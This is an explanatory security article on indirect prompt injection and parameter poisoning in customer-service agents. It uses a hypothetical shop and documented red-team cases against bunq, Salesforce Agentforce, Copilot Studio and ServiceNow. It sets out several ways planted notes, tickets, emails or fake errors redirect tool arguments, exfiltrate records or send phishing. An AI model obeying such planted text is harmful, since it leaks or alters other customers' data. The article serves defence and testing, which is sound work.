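# Injected records and tool parameters in customer-service agents: how forged identifiers redirect actions, and how to stop them

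## How a customer-service agent turns a record into a tool call

A customer-service agent is a program that uses a large language model to answer customers' questions and act on their requests through a company's software. It looks up orders, changes contact details and pays refunds. It takes the details each action needs, such as a customer number, from tickets, order histories and account records. Customers and other outsiders write some of the text in those records, which gives them a way to influence whose account the agent acts on.

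Suppose Ana, customer C-1041 of an online shop, asks the shop's chat agent to confirm the email address on her account. The agent opens her record, which contains a note she wrote a week earlier, claiming that her account has moved to number C-2077. The agent looks up C-2077 and reads out the email address of Ben, an unrelated customer. Ana did this without guessing a password or altering any code. The shop's database returned Ben's address because the request was well formed, came from a trusted program, and named an existing customer.

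The shop's agent has four tools, that is, functions in the shop's software that the model can ask to have run:

- get_customer(customer_id) returns a customer's record.
- list_orders(customer_id) returns that customer's orders.
- update_email(customer_id, new_email) changes the address on the account.
- issue_refund(customer_id, order_id, amount) pays money back.

The names in brackets are parameters, and the values that fill them in a particular request are arguments. All four tools need a customer number. Such tools are ordinary, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, lists among its first examples one that fetches account details for a given user ID and another that refunds a lost order.

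### The loop

A tool call is a request by the model to run a named function with given arguments. The surrounding software runs the function. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives each tool's description and parameter list but not its code, so it has no direct way to find out whether get_customer checks anything before returning a record.

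When Ana asks for a new email address on her account, the exchange runs roughly like this:

1. The application adds Ana's request to the conversation. Ahead of it stand the system prompt, which holds the shop's standing instructions to the model, and the definitions of the four tools.
2. The software retrieves the relevant records. It can do this by key, asking the database for the one row numbered C-1041, or by text search, which returns whichever tickets and notes best match the words of the request, whoever wrote them.
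3. The software places the retrieved text in the model's context, meaning everything the model takes as input when it produces its next piece of output.
4. The model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments: update_email, with C-1041 and the new address.
5. The software extracts the name and the arguments and runs the function against the database.
6. The function's result goes back into the context, and the model either makes a further call or answers Ana.

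The agent often retrieves the record through a tool call too. In that case, the model first outputs a call to get_customer, the software runs it and returns the record, and the model then outputs the call to update_email. Anthropic describes this as a loop that the application repeats for as long as the model keeps outputting tool calls.

The trouble starts in step 4, because the string C-1041 is model output. On an ordinary account page, code takes the customer number from the login and inserts it into the database query the same way each time. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on keeping customers' data apart in agent systems, explains that an agent's model samples this argument from a probability distribution that depends on everything in the context, including whatever the agent has retrieved. The user does not choose the argument directly, and nobody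 can derive it from the user's identity. The most probable customer number is usually the right one, but a sentence in a note can make a different number the most probable.

The shop's instructions, Ana's request and the text of her record all reach the model as one sequence, though the formats label its parts. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the application returns a tool's result in a block marked as a tool result, but the message containing that block has the role "user", as do the customer's own messages. OpenAI tells developers that the result should typically be a string, which the model will interpret as needed. These labels are also just input to the model. It can learn to give labelled text less weight, which makes undue influence rarer, but the format doesn't prevent it.

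The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes the same view. Its statement in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* says that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is the short fragment of text that a model produces at each step. Baig and colleagues add that a system prompt instruction to request only one particular account is just more text in the context, where it competes with the attacker's text.

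### What a record contains, and who wrote it

Ana's record might look like this when get_customer returns it, with two columns added on the right:

| Field | Value | Kind | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| customer_id | C-1041 | typed | The shop's software, once, when the account opens |
| email | ana@example.com | typed | Ana, in her account settings; shop staff |
| last_order | O-5518 | typed | The order system |
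| loyalty_tier | silver | typed | The billing system |
| note | Prefers evening delivery. Asked in May about a late parcel. | free text | Ana, through the contact form; shop staff; the software that files incoming email |

A typed field holds one value of a declared kind, such as an account number or a date, while a free-text field holds prose. Ana can write to both kinds here, but the software accepts only something shaped like an email address in the email field, whereas the note accepts any sentence, including one that mentions another customer's number. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public attack competition, describes a similar case in which a shopping assistant fetches existing product reviews, one of which has the attacker's text in its comment field.

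The model receives only the field names and values, not the two right-hand columns. In the note, a remark by a shop employee appears next to one by Ana, and the model can tell them apart only by style and content unless the shop's software records who wrote each one and passes that on.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, shows how developers connect such agents to tools. Its simulated shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change data. Each order record holds an order number, the customer's user ID and a list of items with product numbers and prices. To return a delivered item, the model has to supply the order number, the item numbers and the identifier of a payment method. The software returns an error if the payment method is not in the customer's profile, but it accepts some other arguments without checking them. In the benchmark's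 airline, for example, the free baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, and the model works out how many bags the passenger must pay for and fills in the number.

Yao and colleagues wanted to measure how well agents serve ordinary customers, and their simulated users are not attackers. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports that the benchmark has since gained a telecom domain and that some of the original tasks remain unsolvable or lack a single right answer. Those faults affect scores, but they are separate from the choice of which checks to put in the software and which arguments to leave to the model, which every real shop also has to make.

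### One customer, or thousands

The shop could put its agent to work in two quite different places.

Ana is the only person signed in to the customer chat. She is the principal, the person on whose authority the agent makes its requests, and her entitlement, the set of customers whose data she may access, contains only her. The shop's software has this information before the model outputs anything, so it could take the customer number from her login instead of having the model supply it. This technique is called session binding. OpenAI similarly advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments they already know, though it presents this as good function design rather than security.

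In a staff assistant, the principal is an employee who works through a queue of tickets and can open the records of many thousands of customers. The login identifies the employee but not the customer the current task concerns. In practice, the assistant often gets that information from the ticket, which the customer wrote. Ana's false note is more dangerous here because an employee who asks the assistant to "sort out this ticket" may never look at the number it acts on.

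### Two directions of attack

Text that Ana has planted can do its work in her own session or in someone else's.

In the opening case, the attacker, Ana, writes a note in her own record that points the agent at another customer's data. When she or an employee handling her ticket starts a session, the agent passes Ben's identifier, C-2077, to the tool instead of hers, C-1041. Ana can then see Ben's orders or change his account.

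Ana can also attack through Ben's session by placing text where his agent will read it. If the shop lets customers attach a message to a gift, her message to Ben sits in an order that his agent will list. If the agent searches the text of old tickets, her ticket about a common problem may come up when Ben reports the same one. Suppose Ben then asks for a refund of 40 euros. Ana has written that refunds of this kind go to account C-1041, and the agent calls issue_refund with her number instead of his. Or Ben asks to correct a typo in his email address, and the agent calls update_email with C-2077 and an address that Ana controls. Ben has done nothing unusual in either case, and he may not see the text that misled his agent.

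Both are cases of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker influences what an agent does by placing text in content the agent will later read. The term comes from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that when an application retrieves outside text, an attacker can remotely reach other people's sessions by planting instructions in data the application is likely to retrieve. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4, and showed that planted text could control whether and how the application called other software.

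When Ana attacks from her own session, she is both the user and the person who wrote the planted text. The injection is still indirect because it reaches the model through a stored record, so a filter on her chat messages would miss it.

In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, a study of shopping and planning assistants, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state something the older definition leaves implicit, that the planted content influences the agent beyond the authority anyone granted to it. Being allowed to publish something doesn't give a person permission to direct the agent that reads it. This describes Ana's note well. The shop invites customers to write notes and wants its agent to read them and act on some of what they contain, such as a preference for evening delivery, but it never meant a note to decide whose account the agent opens.

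An injection can succeed without making the agent do anything unusual. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes attacks that make the agent call a different tool from attacks that keep the intended tool but change an argument. The second kind is called parameter poisoning, and it includes both of Ana's attacks on Ben's session.

### The confused deputy and the missing check

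*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which gave this kind of failure its name in computer security, describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates other programs, let each user name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

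The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and Hardy observes that it had no way to express which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program with broad authority that someone induces to use that authority for a person who lacks it. The shop's agent fits the description if its database account can open every customer's record. Like the billing file's name, C-2077 is an identifier that anyone can write down, and the agent uses its own authority to act on it. Hardy's compiler ran fixed code that its owners could inspect and repair, whereas the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that developers can reduce the risk and limit the damage, but should not expect to remove it.

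The agent could do little harm to Ben, though, if the shop's server blocked access to his record. Object-level authorization is the server's check that the requester may access the particular record named in the request. MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, describes how, without this check, one user can access another's data by changing the key that identifies the record. Engineers call the flaw IDOR (insecure direct object reference) or BOLA (broken object level authorization), terms that overlap but are not quite identical. In MITRE's example, a page lists only the customer's own invoices, but the code behind it fetches any invoice number it receives, so an attacker can bypass the list and send a different number. MITRE recommends checking authorization on every data access.

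Quarkslab, a security company, built a demonstration medical chatbot in which patient 1 had signed in. The model had a tool that returned any patient's history by number, and asking for another patient's data was enough to get it. The testers then added a sentence to the system prompt that limited the model to the signed-in patient, and the same request failed. But when they sent the chatbot a web page with hidden text that presented patient 2's history as necessary for a study, the model called the tool with that number and the records came back. The flaw was in the tool, which would have returned patient 2's history to any caller. Making the tool compare the requested number with the login stopped the attack, even with the weaker system prompt. Quarkslab ran the tests on its own application with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and reported no success rate, so the demonstration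 doesn't show how often a current model would comply.

How much such a check achieves depends on whose session it is. In the customer chat it settles Ana's opening attack, because C-2077 is outside her entitlement whatever the model outputs. In the staff assistant the employee may open both accounts, so the server compares C-2077 with the employee's entitlement, finds it there and returns Ben's record. Baig and colleagues call this design parameter-mediated authorization: the caller names a customer or a tenant (one of several organisations whose data share a system), and the server checks the name against the caller's entitlement. They write the entitlement of a principal p as E(p), and express what a single successful injection can reach as a union over all of it:

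Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for every t in E(p)

For Ana that is one customer's rows, but for an employee with access to 50,000 customers it is all of their rows, even though the ticket on the screen concerns one customer. In the hotel system that Baig and colleagues studied, most users had limited access, but operators of large portfolios had access to many properties, and an injection into one operator's agent could reach all of those properties.

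Even in the customer chat, a perfect check on customer_id doesn't stop one of Ana's attacks. When her text reaches Ben's session and the agent calls update_email with C-2077 and her address, the server receives a request from Ben's session to change Ben's account, which Ben is allowed to do. The false value is in new_email, so checking customer_id against a list of permitted accounts doesn't catch it.

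## How attacker text gets into the records an agent reads

An attacker's text can change a tool call only after it enters a record and the agent retrieves that record. Getting text into a record is usually easy, because companies set up forms, inboxes and ticket systems to collect text from strangers.

### Who holds the pen

The places open to outsiders differ in who can write there and in whose work the text later turns up:

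| Where the text goes | Who can write it | Whose agent usually reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone | Sales or support staff's |
| Inbound email | Anyone with the address | The company's own, often with nobody watching |
| Ticket description | A customer or employee with a login | Support staff's |
| Profile field, such as delivery instructions | The account holder | The account holder's; support staff's |
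| Payment description | Anyone who sends money to the account | The recipient's |
| Product review | Whoever the site allows to post | Other shoppers' |
| Knowledge-base article | Staff, sometimes working from customers' text | Anyone's whose question matches |

Web forms and inboxes are the easiest routes for an attacker. Salesforce, whose customer relationship management (CRM) software many companies use, has a feature called Web-to-Lead. It turns each submission to a form on a company's website into a lead, the record of a possible customer. The visitor needs no account. The security company Capsule Security found flaws in two products for building agents, Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. According to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, an attacker could extract company data through public forms,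 and both vendors issued patches.

Anyone can email an inbox, just as anyone can submit a form, and an arriving email can also start the agent if the company has set it to run on every new message. Nobody needs to ask a question or open a record first. Office assistants have also been vulnerable to attack by email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three chains of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email could lead to data theft without the victim clicking anything.

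Customers usually have to log in to submit a ticket, so the company can find out afterwards who wrote it, but the login doesn't change the text the model receives. A customer who can't read anyone else's tickets can still write text that an employee's agent will read while it has the employee's access. The same is true of free-text profile fields, such as delivery instructions, when an employee opens the account.

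The sender of a payment can choose whose record the payment description enters. If Ana sends Ben money, her description appears in his transaction history. Gift messages in the shop work the same way. Reviews are harder to target because the reviewer can choose the product but not the shopper.

Knowledge-base articles are the hardest of these for an outsider to insert text into, because staff write them. That protection weakens if the same search index also holds old tickets, or if someone drafts an article by copying from a ticket.

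### Lookup by key and lookup by search

When the agent looks up a record by key, the note in it doesn't have to rank above other text to be retrieved. It can stay there for months, and it enters the model's context the next time someone opens that customer's record or works through that queue, unless the software leaves the field out. A list of recent items works similarly, but only for a limited time, because Ana's payment will drop off the list as newer ones come in.

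Text search sets a harder condition. Many search systems use an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers) in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software computes a vector for the request q and for every stored document. It scores each document by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and passes the K highest-scoring documents to the language model. A planted document d gets through only if

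sim(q, d) > s_K(q)

where s_K(q) is the score of the K-th best document that the attacker did not write.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier tests of indirect prompt injection assumed the agent would retrieve the planted text. Some testers put the text in the latest email and had the user ask about that email. Others searched a collection with a single malicious document in it.

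Chang and colleagues instead used 11 public search collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. They ran 100 questions on each, added one malicious document per question, and counted how often it appeared in the top five results. Plain attack text never reached the top five in any collection. Text that an optimisation program had tuned to the question almost always did in seven collections, and usually did so more than 80% of the time in two harder ones. The tuning cost as little as 21 US cents per question.

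The attack's success depended on how well the honest documents answered the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. In MS MARCO, one of the harder collections, the fifth-best honest document scored as high as 0.82 on questions where the attack failed, against an average of 0.75 where it succeeded. By the same logic, a shop with a dozen good articles on late parcels is harder to attack on that subject than on one its help pages barely mention.

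The result of zero for plain text may not apply to support tickets. The plain text in that test was a general demand to answer "Yes", unrelated to the questions, whereas a ticket from Ana about a late parcel is relevant to questions about late parcels. Chang and colleagues also ran a test on one person's mailbox from the Enron collection, a public set of real company emails, with ten questions drawn from the mailbox's history. A much cruder baseline, which only echoed the wording of the question, reached the top five every time in three of four tasks given to a single agent, and 56% of the time in the fourth. An on-topic ticket in a real support system probably falls somewhere between the two extremes, but Chang and colleagues did not measure where.

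The attacker faces some practical limits. The tuned text works best if she knows or correctly guesses which embedding model the company uses. Text tuned on one small open model came up only 10% of the time in a search that used an OpenAI model. She also has to anticipate the question, although rewording it lowered retrieval by less than 10% in most collections. Chang and colleagues say the effect might be reduced by hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, or by reranking, in which another model re-sorts the results, but they did not test either.

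Retrieval also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the text. In the mailbox test, the tuned emails always reached GPT-4o, a model from 2024, yet a single agent built on it ran the attacker's code in only 2% to 4% of trials. When several GPT-4o agents divided the work, the figure rose to as much as 80%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that ran the code treated it as a trusted teammate's work and never saw the email it came from.

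Some systems also store earlier search results, so a single submission can reach many people. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park describes an attacker who submits a title and some text through a feedback form or a comment. The service stores both and later returns them to any user who asks for something with a similar title. Park gives no figure for how often this works.

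In each documented case below, the agent opened the planted text because someone asked for that record or list, or because a message had just arrived. The text did not have to rank in a search, so these cases are a better guide than the search experiments to ordinary customer-service work, where most lookups use a customer, order or ticket number.

### A two-cent transfer and a delivery note

Two of the cases left the database lookup alone and changed what the agent did with the result.

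The first case concerns bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) explain how their security company, Blue41, sent a target customer €0.02 and wrote the attack text in the transfer's description. The customer then only had to ask the assistant for recent transactions. When the assistant fetched them, the description entered the model's context, and the reply contained a phishing message disguised as a request from the bank to log in again. Such a message can mention the customer's real transactions and appears inside the bank's own app, so it would be far more convincing than a phishing email.

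Vissers and Van hamme report no change to the tool call's arguments. The assistant looked up the right customer's transactions, and the planted text affected only the reply. bunq already had filters, but the text was written to look like ordinary payment lines and did not look malicious until the assistant combined it with other data. The bank then added further protections, and Blue41 says the two companies together confirmed that these stopped the attack. This was a controlled demonstration, and the only account of bunq's response is Blue41's own case study.

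Park's main example has a customer-service employee in it. Trend Micro built a test agent called Pandora and connected it to Chinook, a sample database that developers use for practice. The attacker writes in a field that customers fill in, such as feedback or delivery instructions. Later the employee asks for that customer's purchase record, and the agent works in a fixed order:

1. The model classifies the employee's question.
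2. The model turns the question into a database query.
3. The database runs the query, without the model.
4. The model summarises the result for the employee.

The planted text first reaches the model in step 4, after the query has run, so it can't change which customer the agent looks up. But the agent could also send email. Instead of letting it summarise the purchases, the attacker's text made it write and send staff an email that imitated a security notice from the company's IT department and contained a disguised link. Trend Micro had built the agent itself, so no vendor had to respond, and no real customers were involved.

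The fixed order gave Pandora some accidental protection. An agent that works in a loop can read the planted text and then make another lookup, which the text can influence.

### Salesforce leads that pulled in other records

ForcedLeak and SalesBleed both used that second lookup. Noma Security, which sells security for AI agents, made ForcedLeak public in September 2025. The attacker fills in the description field of a Web-to-Lead form, and an employee later asks Agentforce about that lead.

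Willison recounts in *ForcedLeak* that the planted text in the demonstration contained several questions for the agent, including a request for the email addresses of the company's leads. It also contained an instruction to end the reply with an image whose web address included the answer. When the employee's screen loaded the image, it would send the email addresses to whoever controlled the server. The employee had asked about one lead, but the agent also retrieved data about the others.

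Salesforce limited which sites could supply images, but one allowed domain had expired, so an attacker could have registered it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing Trusted URLs, a list of approved destinations for links. *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025) reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and affected organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* says the method "could have been used" for theft, which suggests a demonstration rather than an attack on real customers.

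A year later, researchers at Zenity Labs bypassed Trusted URLs. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes their attack, SalesBleed, which Zenity published on 24 September 2026. The attacker again writes in a Web-to-Lead form, but this time the text takes effect when an Agentforce agent processes the lead in the normal course of business. The planted text led the agent to use the Query Records tool to fetch company names and deal sizes from the firm's accounts. Zenity notes that the same method could have fetched any other data within the tool's reach, which in a typical installation includes contacts.

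The data then left through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find the server behind a web address. If an address contains stolen data, looking it up can pass that data to the attacker, even if no page loads. 三村 (2026) adds in a Japanese news report, *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, that an attacker could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, the workplace chat service.

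Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August. Poireault mentions no victims, so SalesBleed too appears to have been a demonstration. Both of Salesforce's repairs dealt with how the data got out. That is a sensible place to start, but it would not protect Ben if the planted text had changed his email address inside the database. The company has been cautious about the injection itself. After an earlier finding by Zenity, it told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that it had added several layers of controls and that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area".

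### An email that set both the query and the recipient

The consulting firm McKinsey built a customer-service agent on Copilot Studio, and Microsoft used it in a video to show what the platform could do. The agent read incoming email, filled in missing details from customer databases, and forwarded each request to the right employee. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how Zenity's researchers built a simplified version of the agent, connected it to a Salesforce database, and attacked the copy.

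The researchers put the attack text in the body of an email, and the email's arrival was enough to start the agent. In an earlier test, they had got the agent to disclose the names of its data sources and tools. They now sent an email disguised as a correction to the agent's instructions, in which they asked for the contents of a file to be sent to an outside address. The file listed which employee was responsible for which customer account. The agent sent all of it, about ten rows. In a similar email, the researchers asked for every account record in the Salesforce database, and the agent sent dozens, as many as would fit in one message.

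The attack changed two tool arguments. The tool that fetches Salesforce records returned a list of all accounts instead of the details of one customer's request, and the "To" field of the outgoing email held the attacker's address instead of an employee's. Changing the recipient is parameter poisoning, like Ana's attack on Ben's email address.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical, and paid an $8,000 reward. It did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a filter that recognises likely injections. The demonstration emails no longer work, but Sharbat expects other wordings to work, because a filter can't catch every way to phrase the same request. No McKinsey client lost data in the test. The test used a copy of the agent, so it doesn't prove that the live agent would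 have behaved the same way, although Zenity designed the copy to have similar access.

### A ticket that named another ticket

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run their service desks. AppOmni, a security company, tested ServiceNow's Now Assist agents with two tickets. One held confidential information, and the other belonged to a user who could create tickets but not read other people's.

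A ServiceNow user wrote instructions in the description of his own ticket for any agent that read it to open a confidential ticket by number and copy its description into his. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the user's ticket, a routine task. That agent couldn't edit records, so it passed the work to another that could. The second agent read the confidential ticket and wrote the contents into the user's ticket, where he could read them. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

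The attacker supplied at least three arguments: the number of the ticket to read, the number of the ticket to change, and the text to put in it. ServiceNow's access rules had blocked the user when he tried to open the confidential ticket himself, but they did not stop the agents, because Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. The shop's staff assistant has the same gap.

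In other tests, AppOmni used more complex text to make an agent give an attacker's account the administrator role, and to send data out by email. All of this was testing by AppOmni, not an attack on ServiceNow's customers. (The same company's BodySnatcher finding, which destinationCRM's *AI in CRM* describes, concerned weak identity checks and needed no planted text.)

When AppOmni reported the results, ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation but said it would not change the product, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. It also emailed customers about the risk, as AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports, and left agents able to call on each other by default.

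ServiceNow has a point, since no component malfunctioned. AppOmni itself says the attack depends on settings that customers control and works only if the tools can run without a person approving each step. But by default, agents can find and call on each other. Aaron Costello, who ran the tests, told AdExchanger that customers should have to switch this feature on themselves. His argument seems stronger for a service desk, since AppOmni found that many administrators don't know their agents are grouped together.

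### Swapping one customer for another

None of these cases shows an attacker replacing one customer's number with another's in a live product. The bunq and Trend Micro demonstrations produced phishing without changing the lookup. ForcedLeak, SalesBleed and the Copilot Studio copy changed the lookup, but they widened it to many records instead of pointing it at one particular person. The ServiceNow test is the closest, because the agent opened a specific record that the attacker had named, but that record was a ticket rather than a customer account. Quarkslab's medical chatbot did swap one patient's number for another's, but it was a test application.

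How researchers choose their demonstrations may explain part of this. A security company will get more attention from a vendor by extracting a list of every account than by sending one refund to the wrong person. A swapped customer number may also be harder to notice afterwards, because the log shows a normal tool call with a valid number, while a bulk export or a link to an unknown server looks unusual.

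Each part of a swap has worked separately in tests. In AppOmni's tests, planted text determined which record an agent opened and changed the contents of another. In Zenity's, it determined where an email went. To the model, a ticket number and a customer number are both short strings that fill an argument, so there is little reason to expect a customer number to be safer.

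## How an injected value becomes a tool argument

In the ServiceNow test, the administrator asked only for a category, so anyone who compared that request with the agents' actions could have spotted the attack. The Copilot Studio agent normally sent emails, so the recipient's address was a much better clue than the act of sending one.

### A new action or a changed value

In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) contrast parameter poisoning, which changes only the arguments, with instruction-level injection, in which planted text makes the agent take an action that the user's task did not call for. They illustrate parameter poisoning with a bank transfer. The user asks an agent to pay someone whose account number is in a payee record that the attacker can't edit. The attacker plants their own account number in other text that the agent reads, and the agent sends the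 requested transfer there.

They count an attack as a success when the attacker's information causes his intended value to appear in a tool call that the software executes. This happened in 93% of their cases with one undefended model and 58% with another. A filter can't flag every changed value, because much of a customer-service agent's job is changing values. When Ben asks to change the email address on his account, the correct argument is an address his record has never contained.

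In parameter poisoning, the planted text doesn't have to become an instruction. The agent can copy an untrusted value into an argument, and the software then treats the value as trusted. An agent that never obeyed a command found in a record could still send money to the wrong account. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* argues that most definitions of prompt injection are too narrow because they describe data that turns into instructions.

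In *SoK*, a review of attacks on running agents, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a distinction that helps with the case of Ana and Ben. In over-privileged invocation, which they liken to the confused deputy, an agent uses more authority than the request justifies. In argument injection, the tool and the credentials are both legitimate, but a manipulated argument takes the effect beyond the task. They compare argument injection to server-side request forgery, an attack on websites in which a trusted server passes on a request that an outsider has shaped.

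Ana's ticket in the staff assistant exploits both faults. Her attack on Ben's email address goes through his own session and uses only argument injection, so narrower access would not prevent it.

### What a source may decide

Wang and colleagues write an action that calls a tool as a pair, (g, θ), where g is the tool and θ stands for its arguments. At step t the model chooses the action from a probability distribution π that depends on the user's task T, the tool descriptions C, and the history H of earlier calls and their results:

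(g_t, θ_t) ~ π(· | T, C, H_t)

Ana's note enters through H, in the same tool results as the shop's typed fields. To separate them, Wang and colleagues put a fact between the source and the argument. A source r is a region of text with a single origin, such as the note field. A fact f is something the agent needs to establish before it can fill in an argument, such as whose account a ticket concerns. They then define:

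A_T(r, f) = 1 if r has authority to support f under task T, and 0 otherwise

The full path runs from source to evidence to fact to argument. In Ana's case, the source is her ticket description, the evidence is her sentence about a merger, the supposed fact is that her account is now C-2077, and the argument is customer_id.

Authority belongs to a source and a fact together, and only for a given task. Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant to deal with a ticket in which Ana complains about an order and asks for a new email address. A shop could reasonably set the values like this:

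| Argument | Fact the agent needs | Ticket description | Login that filed the ticket | Order system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new_email | Which address Ana wants | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| order_id | Which of her orders she means | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| customer_id | Whose account this is | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| amount | What she paid for the order | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent should take the new address from the ticket description, because only Ana knows which one she wants, but it shouldn't rely on the description to decide whose account to change. If the shop hid descriptions from the agent, Ana couldn't redirect it, but the agent couldn't do its work either. Wang and colleagues have some evidence of this problem. When they removed the task-specific part of their defence, AuthorityFlow, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83% to 60%, while attacks succeeded about as rarely as before.

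The values also change with the task. If the employee asks only which account number the customer mentions, the description is the right place to look.

A fact can also be an intermediate step. Ben's record contains C-2077 in a typed field that no outsider can edit, so a program that only searched for the string would find it in a trustworthy place. But that record shows only that C-2077 is Ben's number, while the claim that it is now Ana's comes from the description alone.

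The notation doesn't fit every customer-service attack. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit content such as emails, reviews and transaction notes. The attacker may also know the task and the tools, but can't alter the user's request. This fits the staff assistant and Ana's attacks through Ben's session. It fits badly when Ana is signed in to her own chat, because she also writes the request there. The shop then can't let the request determine whose account the agent opens.

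The other problem is that an employee who types "sort out this ticket" has told the agent to follow a stranger's wishes, within limits that nobody has stated. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* calls the abuse of this permission "delegation exploitation". The user did ask the agent to follow the document, but the attacker uses that permission for something the user can't have meant. Someone at the shop has to decide where the limit lies before the notation can record it.

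### Five routes to the same argument

Ana can try to get C-2077 into customer_id in at least five ways.

The most direct method is to give the agent an instruction. The attacker writes in her note that the agent should use C-2077 for this request, and the model treats the sentence as a command. AppOmni's tester did much the same with a ticket number. However, customers' notes rarely contain sentences addressed to the agent, so a filter can look for them.

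She can instead state a false fact without giving the agent any instruction, for example that the shop merged her account into C-2077, or that the number on file contains a typing error. AgentPI, the benchmark in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, includes such attacks under the name parameter manipulation. The agent has to use a value from the result of one tool call, such as an account number or a filename, in the next call, and the planted text leads it to choose the wrong value. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the defences that almost eliminated attacks that switch the agent to a different tool did little against parameter manipulation.

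Honest customers write such sentences too, because they also open duplicate accounts and mistype their numbers, and a true claim of a merger can have exactly the same wording as a false one. A false fact can also change a value that the agent works out itself. AgentPI includes attacks that distort a comparison or calculation, and others that invent a condition so that the agent follows the wrong branch of its instructions. If the shop refunds the full price only for parcels that arrive more than ten days late, Ana can raise the amount in issue_refund by lying about a date, without mentioning a sum of money.

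A third way is to invent an error. Real error messages often tell the agent which values a tool will accept, and a useful agent corrects its call and tries again. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, built 150 test cases that exploit this habit, an attack they call error hijacking. In one, a user asks the agent to read an invoice file and pay the exact amount. Instead of the invoice, the file tool returns a fake notice that the system is processing payments in batches and can't take exact amounts, along with a recipient and a sum to use. The agent pays 9,999 to the attacker instead of 98.70 to the supplier.

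Error hijacking succeeded against undefended agents in 67% of cases with Qwen3-max and 49% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. Ordinary injections, placed in content such as emails and web pages, succeeded in 39% and 17% of cases with the same models. Lin and colleagues argue that models trained to follow instructions closely treat messages from tools as binding rules. The higher success rates for error hijacking are consistent with this explanation, but the two sets of cases also involved different tasks.

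These rates probably overstate what Ana could do. The attacker in the test is a compromised tool provider who controls everything the tool returns, while Ana controls only one note inside an otherwise normal result. A fake error in that note would appear beside a customer record that had plainly loaded. The category also includes attacks that don't substitute a value. In another of Lin and colleagues' examples, the false error sends the agent to a different tool.

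The fourth route uses only an identifier, so a filter that looks for suspicious language won't catch it. Suppose the shop lets members of a household link their accounts, and each profile has a linked_account field that the customer fills in. Ana enters Ben's number, C-2077. The software may check that the number is in the right format and that the customer exists, but neither check shows that Ben agreed. Later an employee asks the assistant for all the household's orders. The assistant finds C-2077 in a typed field in the shop's own database and passes it to list_orders.

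Finally, Ana can inject a value that the agent uses in an earlier lookup, so that the lookup's result redirects a later call. Staff often need to find a customer from an order, so suppose their assistant also has the tool find_customer(order_id). Ana complains in her ticket about order O-7730, which is Ben's. The agent calls find_customer with that number, the order system correctly returns Ben's customer number, C-2077, and the agent uses it in its next call. Ana never wrote C-2077 and doesn't need to know it. If the tool searches by name, she only needs Ben's name.

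This last route gets past a check that covers only the source of the final value, since C-2077 came straight from the order system. Wang and colleagues therefore require every fact used to reach that value to come from a source with authority over it. The order system can establish who placed O-7730, but Ana's description can't establish that the order is hers. A hurried human clerk could make the same mistake, and in both cases the remedy is to compare the customer who placed the order with the customer who filed the ticket.

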